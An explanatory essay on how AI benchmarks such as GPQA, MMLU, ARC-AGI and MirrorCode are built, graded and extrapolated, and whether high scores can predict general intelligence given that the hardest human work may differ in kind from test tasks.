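# Why AI benchmarks may miss the hardest human work, and what that means for predicting general intelligence

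## What a benchmark score is and how forecasts are made from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Benchmark scores are the most common evidence of how capable AI has become, and many forecasts of when AI will match people in all areas start from them. Critics object that the hardest things people do, such as directing a research programme for years, do not fit into such tests, and that even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of general intelligence.

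Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research as well as measured its progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, the first speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the best AI of the day did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network far outperformed other programs on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. That success set off the wave of neural-network research that led to today's systems.

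### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and divides each into a phenomenon (the ability of interest, such as scientific reasoning), a task that stands in for it, a metric that turns answers into a number, and a claim about the phenomenon that the number supports. Running the test also requires a grader and instructions for the system, and interpreting the result requires a human score for comparison.

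GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-expert checkers got wrong.

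Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reproduces one of the physics questions, which concerns two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The system has to pick the energy difference that would let an observer clearly tell the states apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. Under the uncertainty principle, the energy of a state that lasts for a time τ is blurred by roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The blur is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the longer-lived one. The energy difference has to be larger than the blur, and only 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is.

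Vals AI, a company that tests models, adds instructions to the question telling the model to reason step by step and then state its answer in a fixed phrase. A short program searches the output for that phrase and checks only the letter, not the reasoning. A lucky guess therefore gets the same credit as a correct derivation, and a correct derivation that ends in the wrong format scores zero. The research group Epoch AI found that the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required format. Bean and colleagues found this kind of grading, called exact match, in 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

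The metric for GPQA is accuracy, the share of questions answered with the right letter. With so few questions, chance can noticeably affect the score. If the accuracy is *p* and the number of questions is *n*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 72% on 198 questions, that is about 3 percentage points, so two systems whose scores differ by two points may well be equally good. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

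The way a test is set up can affect a score more than chance does. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test setup, but developers often do not publish their prompts, so outsiders can rarely trace the cause.

GPQA has several human baselines. On the full set, people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over half an hour on average. For the Diamond subset, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses an expert baseline of 81.2%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of the documentation for a UK government library of AI tests, gives 69.7% and credits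 the original paper. That lower figure more likely comes from OpenAI, which recruited its own experts in 2024. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The date when AI "passed the experts" therefore depends on which baseline is used. OpenAI's o1 model scored 77.3% in September 2024, which was above the 69.7% baseline but below the 81.2% one. OpenAI's o3 passed the higher baseline a few months later, with 87.7%.

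MMLU, an older and broader benchmark, has a similar design. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, using practice exams and course material that students found free online. To grade a model, they compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the highest as its answer. Crowd workers scored 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where available and educated guesses elsewhere. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading language model, scored 43.9%. By early 2026 leading models scored over 90%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts.

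All these numbers rest on the assumption that the system has not seen the questions before. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the field's basic method as splitting data in two, letting developers do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking the resulting models on the test part. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a system's training data, undermines this method because a model can then score well from memory. Because training data is drawn from across the internet, contamination can happen unintentionally. The quantum-states question, for example, appears on at least two public web pages. Vals AI shows the question with its options in two different orders. Shuffling the options stops a model from relying on a memorised letter, but it can still rely on a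 memorised answer. Epoch AI keeps automated programs away from its records of test runs so that the questions do not leak into future training data. Deliberate contamination is harder to establish. In 2025 critics alleged that Meta may have trained its Llama 4 model on test data, but Meta disputed this.

### Language models, agents and three kinds of scaling

Most systems given these tests are language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and this lets it produce text. Many current models also handle images and sound. An agent is a language model with additional software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and carry out a series of actions with little human oversight. A language model can answer the quantum-states question without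 this software, but finding and repairing a fault in a large program usually takes an agent.

Scaling means improving AI by using more computation. The word covers three practices, and an argument that scaling has stopped working for one of them may not apply to the others.

Scaling pre-training means training larger models on more data in the initial phase, when they learn general knowledge from text. This can raise benchmark scores in ways that are hard to predict. When Hendrycks and Burns's team tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU, the models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) all scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while the one with 175 billion scored 43.9%. A trend line through the three smaller models' scores would have been flat, so it would not have predicted the increase.

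Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so the model can make huge numbers of attempts without human graders. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, reported that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning. According to *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, OpenAI used roughly ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on the successor model o3 and still saw clear gains.

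The last kind of scaling happens when someone uses the finished model. Thinking time per task is the computation a model uses for intermediate reasoning before it answers. When Vals AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, turning on extended thinking raised its score from 67.4% to 75.3%, and the model produced nearly eight times as much text per question. A model can also use more computation by attempting each problem many times. On the 2024 round of the same mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000 attempts.

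### From scores to forecasts

Forecasters commonly start by extending a curve of past scores. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared in November 2023, and o1 scored 77.3% ten months later. A straight line through those two points passes 100% in March 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters prefer an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches that limit. The simplest version assumes that the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction, grows at a constant rate. Fitted to the same two points, it predicts about 98% for December 2025. The *AI Index* gives 93% as the best score that year.

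Two points are weak evidence for any curve, and the example leaves out the 25% a system would score by guessing and the possibility that faulty questions put the real maximum below 100%. Still, the method got the direction and approximate level right. Its main weakness is that percentage scores have a maximum, so once systems approach it, the curve has little left to predict.

Some forecasts therefore use a quantity without a ceiling. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that pace holds, a time horizon of one hour will grow to eight hours after three doublings, or 21 months. Anyone can test whether it holds by checking the forecast against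 later results on the same kind of task.

Forecasters then infer a broader ability from the score. They reason roughly that because the model beats PhDs on GPQA Diamond, it can reason about science at the level of a PhD, so it or its successors will soon be able to do a scientist's job. This is the disputed step. Extending the curve lets them predict only GPQA scores, but a scientist's job includes designing experiments, choosing problems and noticing that an instrument is faulty, none of which appears among the 198 questions.

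For people, a high exam score is often good evidence of wider ability. Someone who answers graduate-level physics questions correctly has usually spent years in seminars and laboratories and can do much else that physicists do. A language model reaches its answers differently, so the link between the tested skill and untested ones needs separate evidence. When OpenAI announced o1's result, it said the model was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, but that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

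Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A related concept is carry-over, the extent to which skill on tested tasks brings skill on untested ones. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well on tests before release but worse in real conditions. This gap shows that inferring real-world performance from test scores can fail. Its size may differ a good deal between kinds of work, and it may shrink as models improve.

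General intelligence, the broadest ability that anyone infers from benchmark scores, is the ability to do nearly the whole range of human intellectual tasks at expert level. Some definitions set a lower bar. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten abilities such as reasoning and memory. GPT-5 scored 57% on their scale, which leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects their definition, arguing that human cognition is not general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

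### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems have solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the best scores, around 95%, no longer distinguish one model from another, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared the usual format of short, text-only, easily graded problems obsolete. In February the *International AI Safety Report* still listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things AI could not do. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. But their results on open-ended office work are still uneven, and often fall short of what an expert in the field would accept.

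## The argument from missing hard tasks, premise by premise

The argument against forecasting general intelligence from benchmark scores has four premises:

1. Benchmarks consist mostly of short, self-contained tasks that are easy to grade. A self-contained task comes with all the instructions and materials needed and ends in one deliverable, such as an answer or a program.
2. The hardest things people do, such as building a company or opening up a new field of research, differ from benchmark tasks in kind, and not only in difficulty.
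3. Progress on benchmark tasks does not carry over to the hardest human tasks.
4. General intelligence requires the ability to do the hardest human tasks.

The conclusion is that benchmark scores, however high, do not predict when AI will reach general intelligence.

The argument as stated has a gap. Even if skill does not carry over, scores could still predict performance on hard tasks if a common cause improved both. For example, more computation and research money might make AI better at exam questions and, separately, better at managing a project. A critic therefore also has to show that no common cause makes the two abilities improve together.

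The conclusion removes one reason to expect general intelligence soon, but it is not a reason to expect it late.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

An early version of the argument appeared as a caveat in Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which forecast how well larger successors to GPT-3 would do on benchmarks. OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, and published their scores in 11 task categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

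Finnveden plotted these scores against each model's prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln *q*. The model closest in size to GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had a loss of 2.2, the same as if it had given the correct token a probability of about 11% every time.

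Finnveden rescaled each score to compare categories, using the formula (*a* − *r*)/(*m* − *r*), where *a* is the model's accuracy, *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing and *m* is the estimated maximum. On a four-option test with a maximum of 95%, for example, an accuracy of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.5. Earlier research at OpenAI had found that loss falls predictably as models and their training data grow. Finnveden combined this finding with the relationship between loss and score to estimate how much computation a given score would take.

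Most categories improved at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models' results suggested. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where, as on MMLU, the smaller models made almost no progress and then scores rose sharply. Finnveden extended the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more computation, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought they would more likely than not arrive by the time computation had increased by a factor of 100,000 to 1 million. Finnveden (2023) compared the curves with the results of newer models, up to GPT-4, in two follow-up posts.

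Finnveden's caveat was that none of the benchmarks "stretches the limits of human ability". He thought that even a near-perfect score would be little direct evidence that a system could make longer-term plans, deeply understand particular people or come up with new scientific ideas. His best guess was that a model that beat all the benchmarks could be adapted to customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but would still be much worse than people at many important tasks. He did not rule out that scaling would improve those abilities too.

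Finnveden also described an indirect way the scores might be informative. A draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that a neural network needs about as many parameters to match people at long tasks as at short ones. Long tasks take more computation to train for, because it takes longer to find out whether a change to the network has helped. If the assumption is right, the size at which models master short tests can be used to estimate the size they need for long projects. Scores would then help predict general intelligence even if a model trained only on short tasks could not do long ones. Finnveden was unsure whether task length, in the sense the report needed, was a coherent quantity.

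### Patel's Believer and Skeptic

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *Will scaling work?* in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. It sets out the dispute as a debate between two invented characters.

The character Skeptic sorts benchmarks into two groups. The first group, which includes MMLU, mostly measures recall, and models already match or beat the average person on these tests. One MMLU question that Patel picked at random requires knowing who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. Even the strongest supporters of scaling admit that models are much less intelligent than people, so Skeptic concludes that these tests cannot measure intelligence well.

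Skeptic's other group is tests that require long autonomous work or difficult abstraction, which models fail. On SWE-bench, where a model must change real software projects, GPT-4 scored 1.7% and Claude 2 scored 4.8%. Models also did badly on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy. Skeptic says this is because models trained to predict the next word get very few useful examples of month-long work.

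Believer replies that benchmark scores had improved consistently while computation grew by a factor of 100 million, and that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a tiny fraction of its computation. Models had already gained common sense and some ability to reason, so Believer sees no reason to expect a permanent barrier between mediocre and advanced reasoning. Believer also expects reinforcement learning to help with longer tasks. Once a model completes a task one time in a hundred, developers can reward the successes until it completes the task most of the time, and then move on to harder tasks. Skeptic objects that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities.

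Patel leaned toward Believer. He gave a 70% probability that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce general intelligence by 2040, and a 30% probability that Skeptic was right.

Skeptic's examples of hard tests have not lasted. OpenAI said in February 2026 that a vetted version of SWE-bench was no longer useful, and its *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC series. Reinforcement learning, which Skeptic doubted, was central to o1 and the models that followed it.

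One response is that the tests turned out to be easier than the abilities they were meant to measure. Patel (2025) defends this response in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He writes that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Since Gemini 3 cannot, he thinks it reasonable to conclude that work involves more than he had realised. He now describes general intelligence as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict.

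Patel's main evidence was that AI developers earned a minute fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. He expected the developers' revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but it has grown faster than that. In July 2026, Rob Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, calculated as one month's revenue times twelve. Even that would be about 1% of knowledge workers' wages, or less. So Patel was too pessimistic about revenue growth, but right that models were still far from doing most knowledge work.

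Revising a test after a model passes it can be justified, but if critics can always do so, no result will ever count against their view. They need to say in advance which results would change their minds, and those results depend on what they are claiming.

### Level, rate and inference

People use the argument to support three claims: that AI is weak at the hardest tasks (the level claim), that it is not improving at them (the rate claim), and that we cannot judge either from benchmark scores (the inference claim). Only the inference claim follows from the four premises, but critics often make several together. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, for instance, cites models' weakness on ARC-AGI-2, which is evidence about level, and then describes progress as slow and incremental, which is a claim about rate.

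The level claim can be true while the rate claim is false. The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, graphic design and video. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in late 2025. In mid-2026, HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure had "barely moved" and was still below 5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then gave 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. That agent still failed on more than four projects in five, but the best success rate had risen about sixfold since the index came out. Some of the rise may be due to better software around the model, which the newer agents also had.

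Scores can also stall at a high level. In Patel's debate, Skeptic points out that Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times as much computation as GPT-4 but scored about the same on MMLU and similar tests. Models already did as well as the average person on those tests, so the result was evidence of slow progress but not of low ability. Believer's explanation is that Google's methods had not caught up with OpenAI's.

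The inference claim can hold even when AI is strong and improving quickly. Estimating a time horizon requires some tasks that the system fails. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, completed over 80% of the tasks that the research group METR used for its estimate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that the estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that extended to 60 hours. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but the test could not establish by how much. Harder tasks of the same kind would fix this problem, but not the deeper one described in premise 3.

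Each claim would take different evidence to refute. Evidence against the level claim would be AI doing the hardest tasks reliably, in many fields, and to a standard that experts accept. The recent proofs of famous conjectures are counterexamples in one field, mathematics.

To refute the rate claim, researchers would have to give successive systems the same hard tasks, score them the same way and find clear gains. A pass rate may miss these gains because it counts only successes. Wiblin says AI's performance on messy real-world projects, such as running a shop, has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", and a pass rate would be zero in both cases.

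Critics sometimes make a milder claim, that AI is improving at hard tasks but more slowly than at benchmark tasks. This is hard to check because there is no common unit for measuring progress on both kinds of task. Wiblin points out that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have become 20% better at clearly specified tasks and only 10% better at messy ones. He knows of no test that can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, and considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI.

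The inference claim would be refuted if benchmark scores reliably predicted, in advance, which systems would do better on hard tasks and by how much. A single failure by a high-scoring system is only limited evidence for the claim. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. A top score therefore does not guarantee acceptable work, but the scores would still be useful for forecasting if higher-scoring models came closer to the standard.

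Critics who accept the inference claim also have to apply the same standard to low and high scores. If a score of 4.8% on SWE-bench was evidence in 2023 that AI could not work autonomously, a much higher score obtained without contamination should count as evidence that it can. Critics who dismiss the high score because the test measures the wrong thing have to dismiss the low score too.

### Which premises are in dispute

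Both sides largely accept that benchmarks consist mostly of short, easily graded tasks (premise 1), a format Epoch AI has declared obsolete. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks are longer but still well defined and easy to verify. Tests built from paid work come closer to real jobs. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three of these tests, including the Remote Labor Index, and found their tasks still too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

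Task selection can also make AI look worse than it is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, notes that benchmark designers often choose tasks that current models do badly on compared with people. Finnveden noticed the same problem in 2020 in many tests that designers had filtered to keep only questions an earlier model got wrong.

People disagree more about whether the hardest human tasks differ in kind (premise 2). *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (2025) argues that they do, and lists abilities that the usual tests miss: managing complexity, monitoring one's own progress, learning on the job, judgement and original insight. It opens with a joke by Jack Morris that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend trip. A mathematician replied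 in the comments that anyone who proved the hypothesis would need nearly all the listed abilities, unless AI found a more brute-force route, as it had in chess. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026. If the mathematician is right about what such a proof takes, these abilities do not separate the hardest human work from tasks that AI can do. AI may still lack them on tasks that have no result anyone can check.

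The main disagreement is about carry-over (premise 3). *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, argues much as Believer does that if benchmark trends continue, AI will be able to complete projects lasting several months by itself. It also considers the possibility that AI will keep failing at long, ill-defined work that is hard to check.

Patel sees AI developers' spending as evidence against carry-over. They buy training exercises built to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that a model that learned as people do could pick up these skills on the job. He recalls a biologist who said AI would struggle to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, which was part of her work. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this reply missed the point,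 because jobs are full of small tasks that vary between workplaces and from day to day, and nobody can build a training programme for each one.

Developers might also buy these exercises because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this explanation for browsers and other common tools, but not for skills specific to one company. The developers' spending is therefore only indirect evidence. A direct test would be to train a model on tasks that a program can check, then measure how much it improves on tasks that need human judgement. Wiblin says the size of this improvement is still unknown, at least outside the companies, and could determine whether current training methods are enough.

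Premise 4, that general intelligence requires the ability to do the hardest tasks, depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. The premise holds if general intelligence means expert ability across nearly all intellectual work, or the automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. It may not hold if the standard is a well-educated adult, since few such adults could found a successful company or a new field of science.

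Some forecasters think the premise matters less than it seems, because AI that was good only at AI research could develop a more general successor. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for decades. Wiblin is less sure, because he says nobody knows how many of a human researcher's skills AI would need to improve itself without human help, or whether large numbers of fast but mediocre AI researchers would be enough.

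## What makes a task hard for people and for AI

Whether the hardest human work differs in kind from benchmark tasks (premise 2) depends on what "hardest" means. People usually judge a task's difficulty by how few can do it, how long it takes or how much training it requires, but none of these measures shows how hard the task is for a machine.

### Seven sources of difficulty

A task can be hard for at least seven reasons, and most demanding work combines several of them:

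- Rare knowledge: few people know what the task requires. A person needs years of study to acquire it, while a language model picks up much of it from its training text.
- Length: the task has many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. People tire and forget. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks it has to work from summaries of what it did earlier.
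- Depth of search: many approaches look promising, few work, and the solver may have to follow one a long way before it fails.
- A vague goal: whoever set the task has not said exactly what they want, or does not know.
- Missing context: the necessary information exists, but somewhere the solver cannot easily get at it, such as a colleague's memory.
- Novelty: the task does not closely resemble anything the solver has met before.
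- The cost of knowing whether one has succeeded: checking a GPQA answer against the key takes seconds, but it can take years to find out whether a research programme was worth starting.

The table applies this list to five tasks. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Rare knowledge | Length | Search | Vague goal | Missing context | Novelty | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
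| Answering a GPQA question | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Solving an olympiad problem | Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Rebuilding a large program from its documentation | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Choosing a research question | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | High | High |
| Advising a client whose records conflict | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | High |

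The first task is hard for people because of the knowledge it requires, the second because of the search, and the third because of its length. AI now does well on all three. GPQA is saturated. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked solutions from Google's AI by the same procedure they use for students and gave them a gold-medal score. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that two judges mark every solution, using detailed rubrics that they revise as unexpected answers come in.

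The best argument for premise 2 is that all three tasks have a clear goal and come with the context they need, so success on them is little evidence about tasks that lack either.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode tests how large a program AI can write when it can find out exactly what the program must do. Epoch AI and METR built it from 25 existing programs, ranging from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. The AI has to write a new version of each program without internet access, using the documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the original that it can run but whose code it can't see. If the documentation is unclear, the AI can run the original on an input and look at the output.

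Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the task counts as solved only if the new version's output exactly matches the original's on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, because an AI that could see them all could store the right output for each input.

One of the programs, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it, but this is a guess, since nobody has timed an engineer on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, which is several times faster than even the lowest estimate. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they narrowly fail under the strict rule, but Epoch AI considers them near-perfect.

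The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that at release in 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day attempt cost $2,600. Stronger models have come out since. In early experiments, the best systems could not fully rebuild Pkl, an Apple programming language whose original implementation has roughly 100,000 lines of code.

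Tom Adamczewski, who helped create MirrorCode, expected it to be very hard for AI, but models solved many of the early tasks while he was still developing it. He explained on Epoch AI's podcast that the exact specification lets a model track its progress, so it can keep working productively even when the job involves many times more text than it can process at once.

Contamination may also have helped, since the original programs are open source and the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that AI had rebuilt several programs without any such signs and failed on some that had them. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that it contributed.

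Programming becomes harder for AI when the requirements are less explicit. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of changes to open-source projects, graded against criteria that the projects' maintainers wrote. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of a change. At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, a later model than the one that rebuilt gotree, had the best score, 45.5%. FrontierCode and MirrorCode use different scoring, so 45.5% and 56% are not comparable, but MirrorCode's design largely avoids testing the weaknesses Cognition lists.

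### Moravec's paradox and flat-pack furniture

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains extremely good at both. People see and move without conscious effort, so they do not notice how much computation this takes. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so they overestimate how inherently difficult it is.

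A 2026 test fits this pattern. Staff at Epoch AI laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the instruction manual, and asked them which step first used each part. The top models scored around 40% in May. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

The furniture test would rate low in every column of the table above. It requires no rare knowledge, the goal is clear, and the answers are easy to check. The hard part for AI is matching a drawing to an object. The table has no column for perception because its columns are based on what people find hard.

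Chetan, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness using video. Their *Flat-Pack Bench* consists of multiple-choice questions about recordings of furniture assembly, such as which connection happened first. People answered more than 94% correctly and the best AI system about 41%, according to a report on the study by the radio station 101.5 The Fox, *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. Because the two tests have different designs, the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one manual. Neither result includes the models released since September 2026.

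Moravec's paradox does not apply to everything that people find easy. In the sentence "The cup would not fit in the box because it was too big", people easily see that "it" means the cup. Tests made of such sentences, called Winograd schemas, were once hard for computers because they require everyday knowledge about objects. Burnham recalls that a high score on these tests was one of five conditions on a list for recognizing general intelligence. Language models now score close to the maximum on them.

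Models still make some mistakes in everyday reasoning. When asked how to get to a nearby carwash to have a car cleaned, some suggest walking. Epoch AI compares these errors to human cognitive biases, since they often come from not thinking carefully enough, and says they are getting harder to find. By May 2026, the best models scored close to the human average on SimpleBench, which is designed to test for similar mistakes systematically.

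### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI tests are deliberately easy for people and hard for AI. The researcher François Chollet devised them to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems rather than stored knowledge. The puzzles in the first two versions show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

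Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, at least two untrained members of the public found the solution, out of up to ten people who tried. A puzzle could qualify even if eight people failed it, so "easy for people" here means that some ordinary people can solve a puzzle, not that most can.

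AI made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years and then improved very quickly. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said that scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% that December, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, was already preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-2, which its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described as "verified easy for humans, harder for AI". In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

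ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games that come without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a system can lose points on a game it finishes. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% that spring. The model that could do weeks of programming in 14 hours thus scored below 1% on games that members of the public could finish.

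Part of this contrast came from how the games were set up. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but it too did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. Its apparent inability to learn new rules was partly due to losing its earlier reasoning. MirrorCode allows compaction, so Opus 4.7's results on the two benchmarks come from different conditions.

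GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% in September 2026 also depended on software that preserved its reasoning; under standard conditions, it scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares its play with that of about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than AI.

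The games are now easier for AI than for people when measured by actions, but still much harder when measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is more than $139 per game, since the test set was only part of the benchmark's 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players less than $18 per game, including the bonus for finishing.

GPT-6.2 later scored 100% with its reasoning preserved but 70.3% under the standard conditions, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Much cheaper systems can also play the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard, using an openly available model on a single graphics processor. The system tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and saves what it has confirmed or ruled out in files it can consult later.

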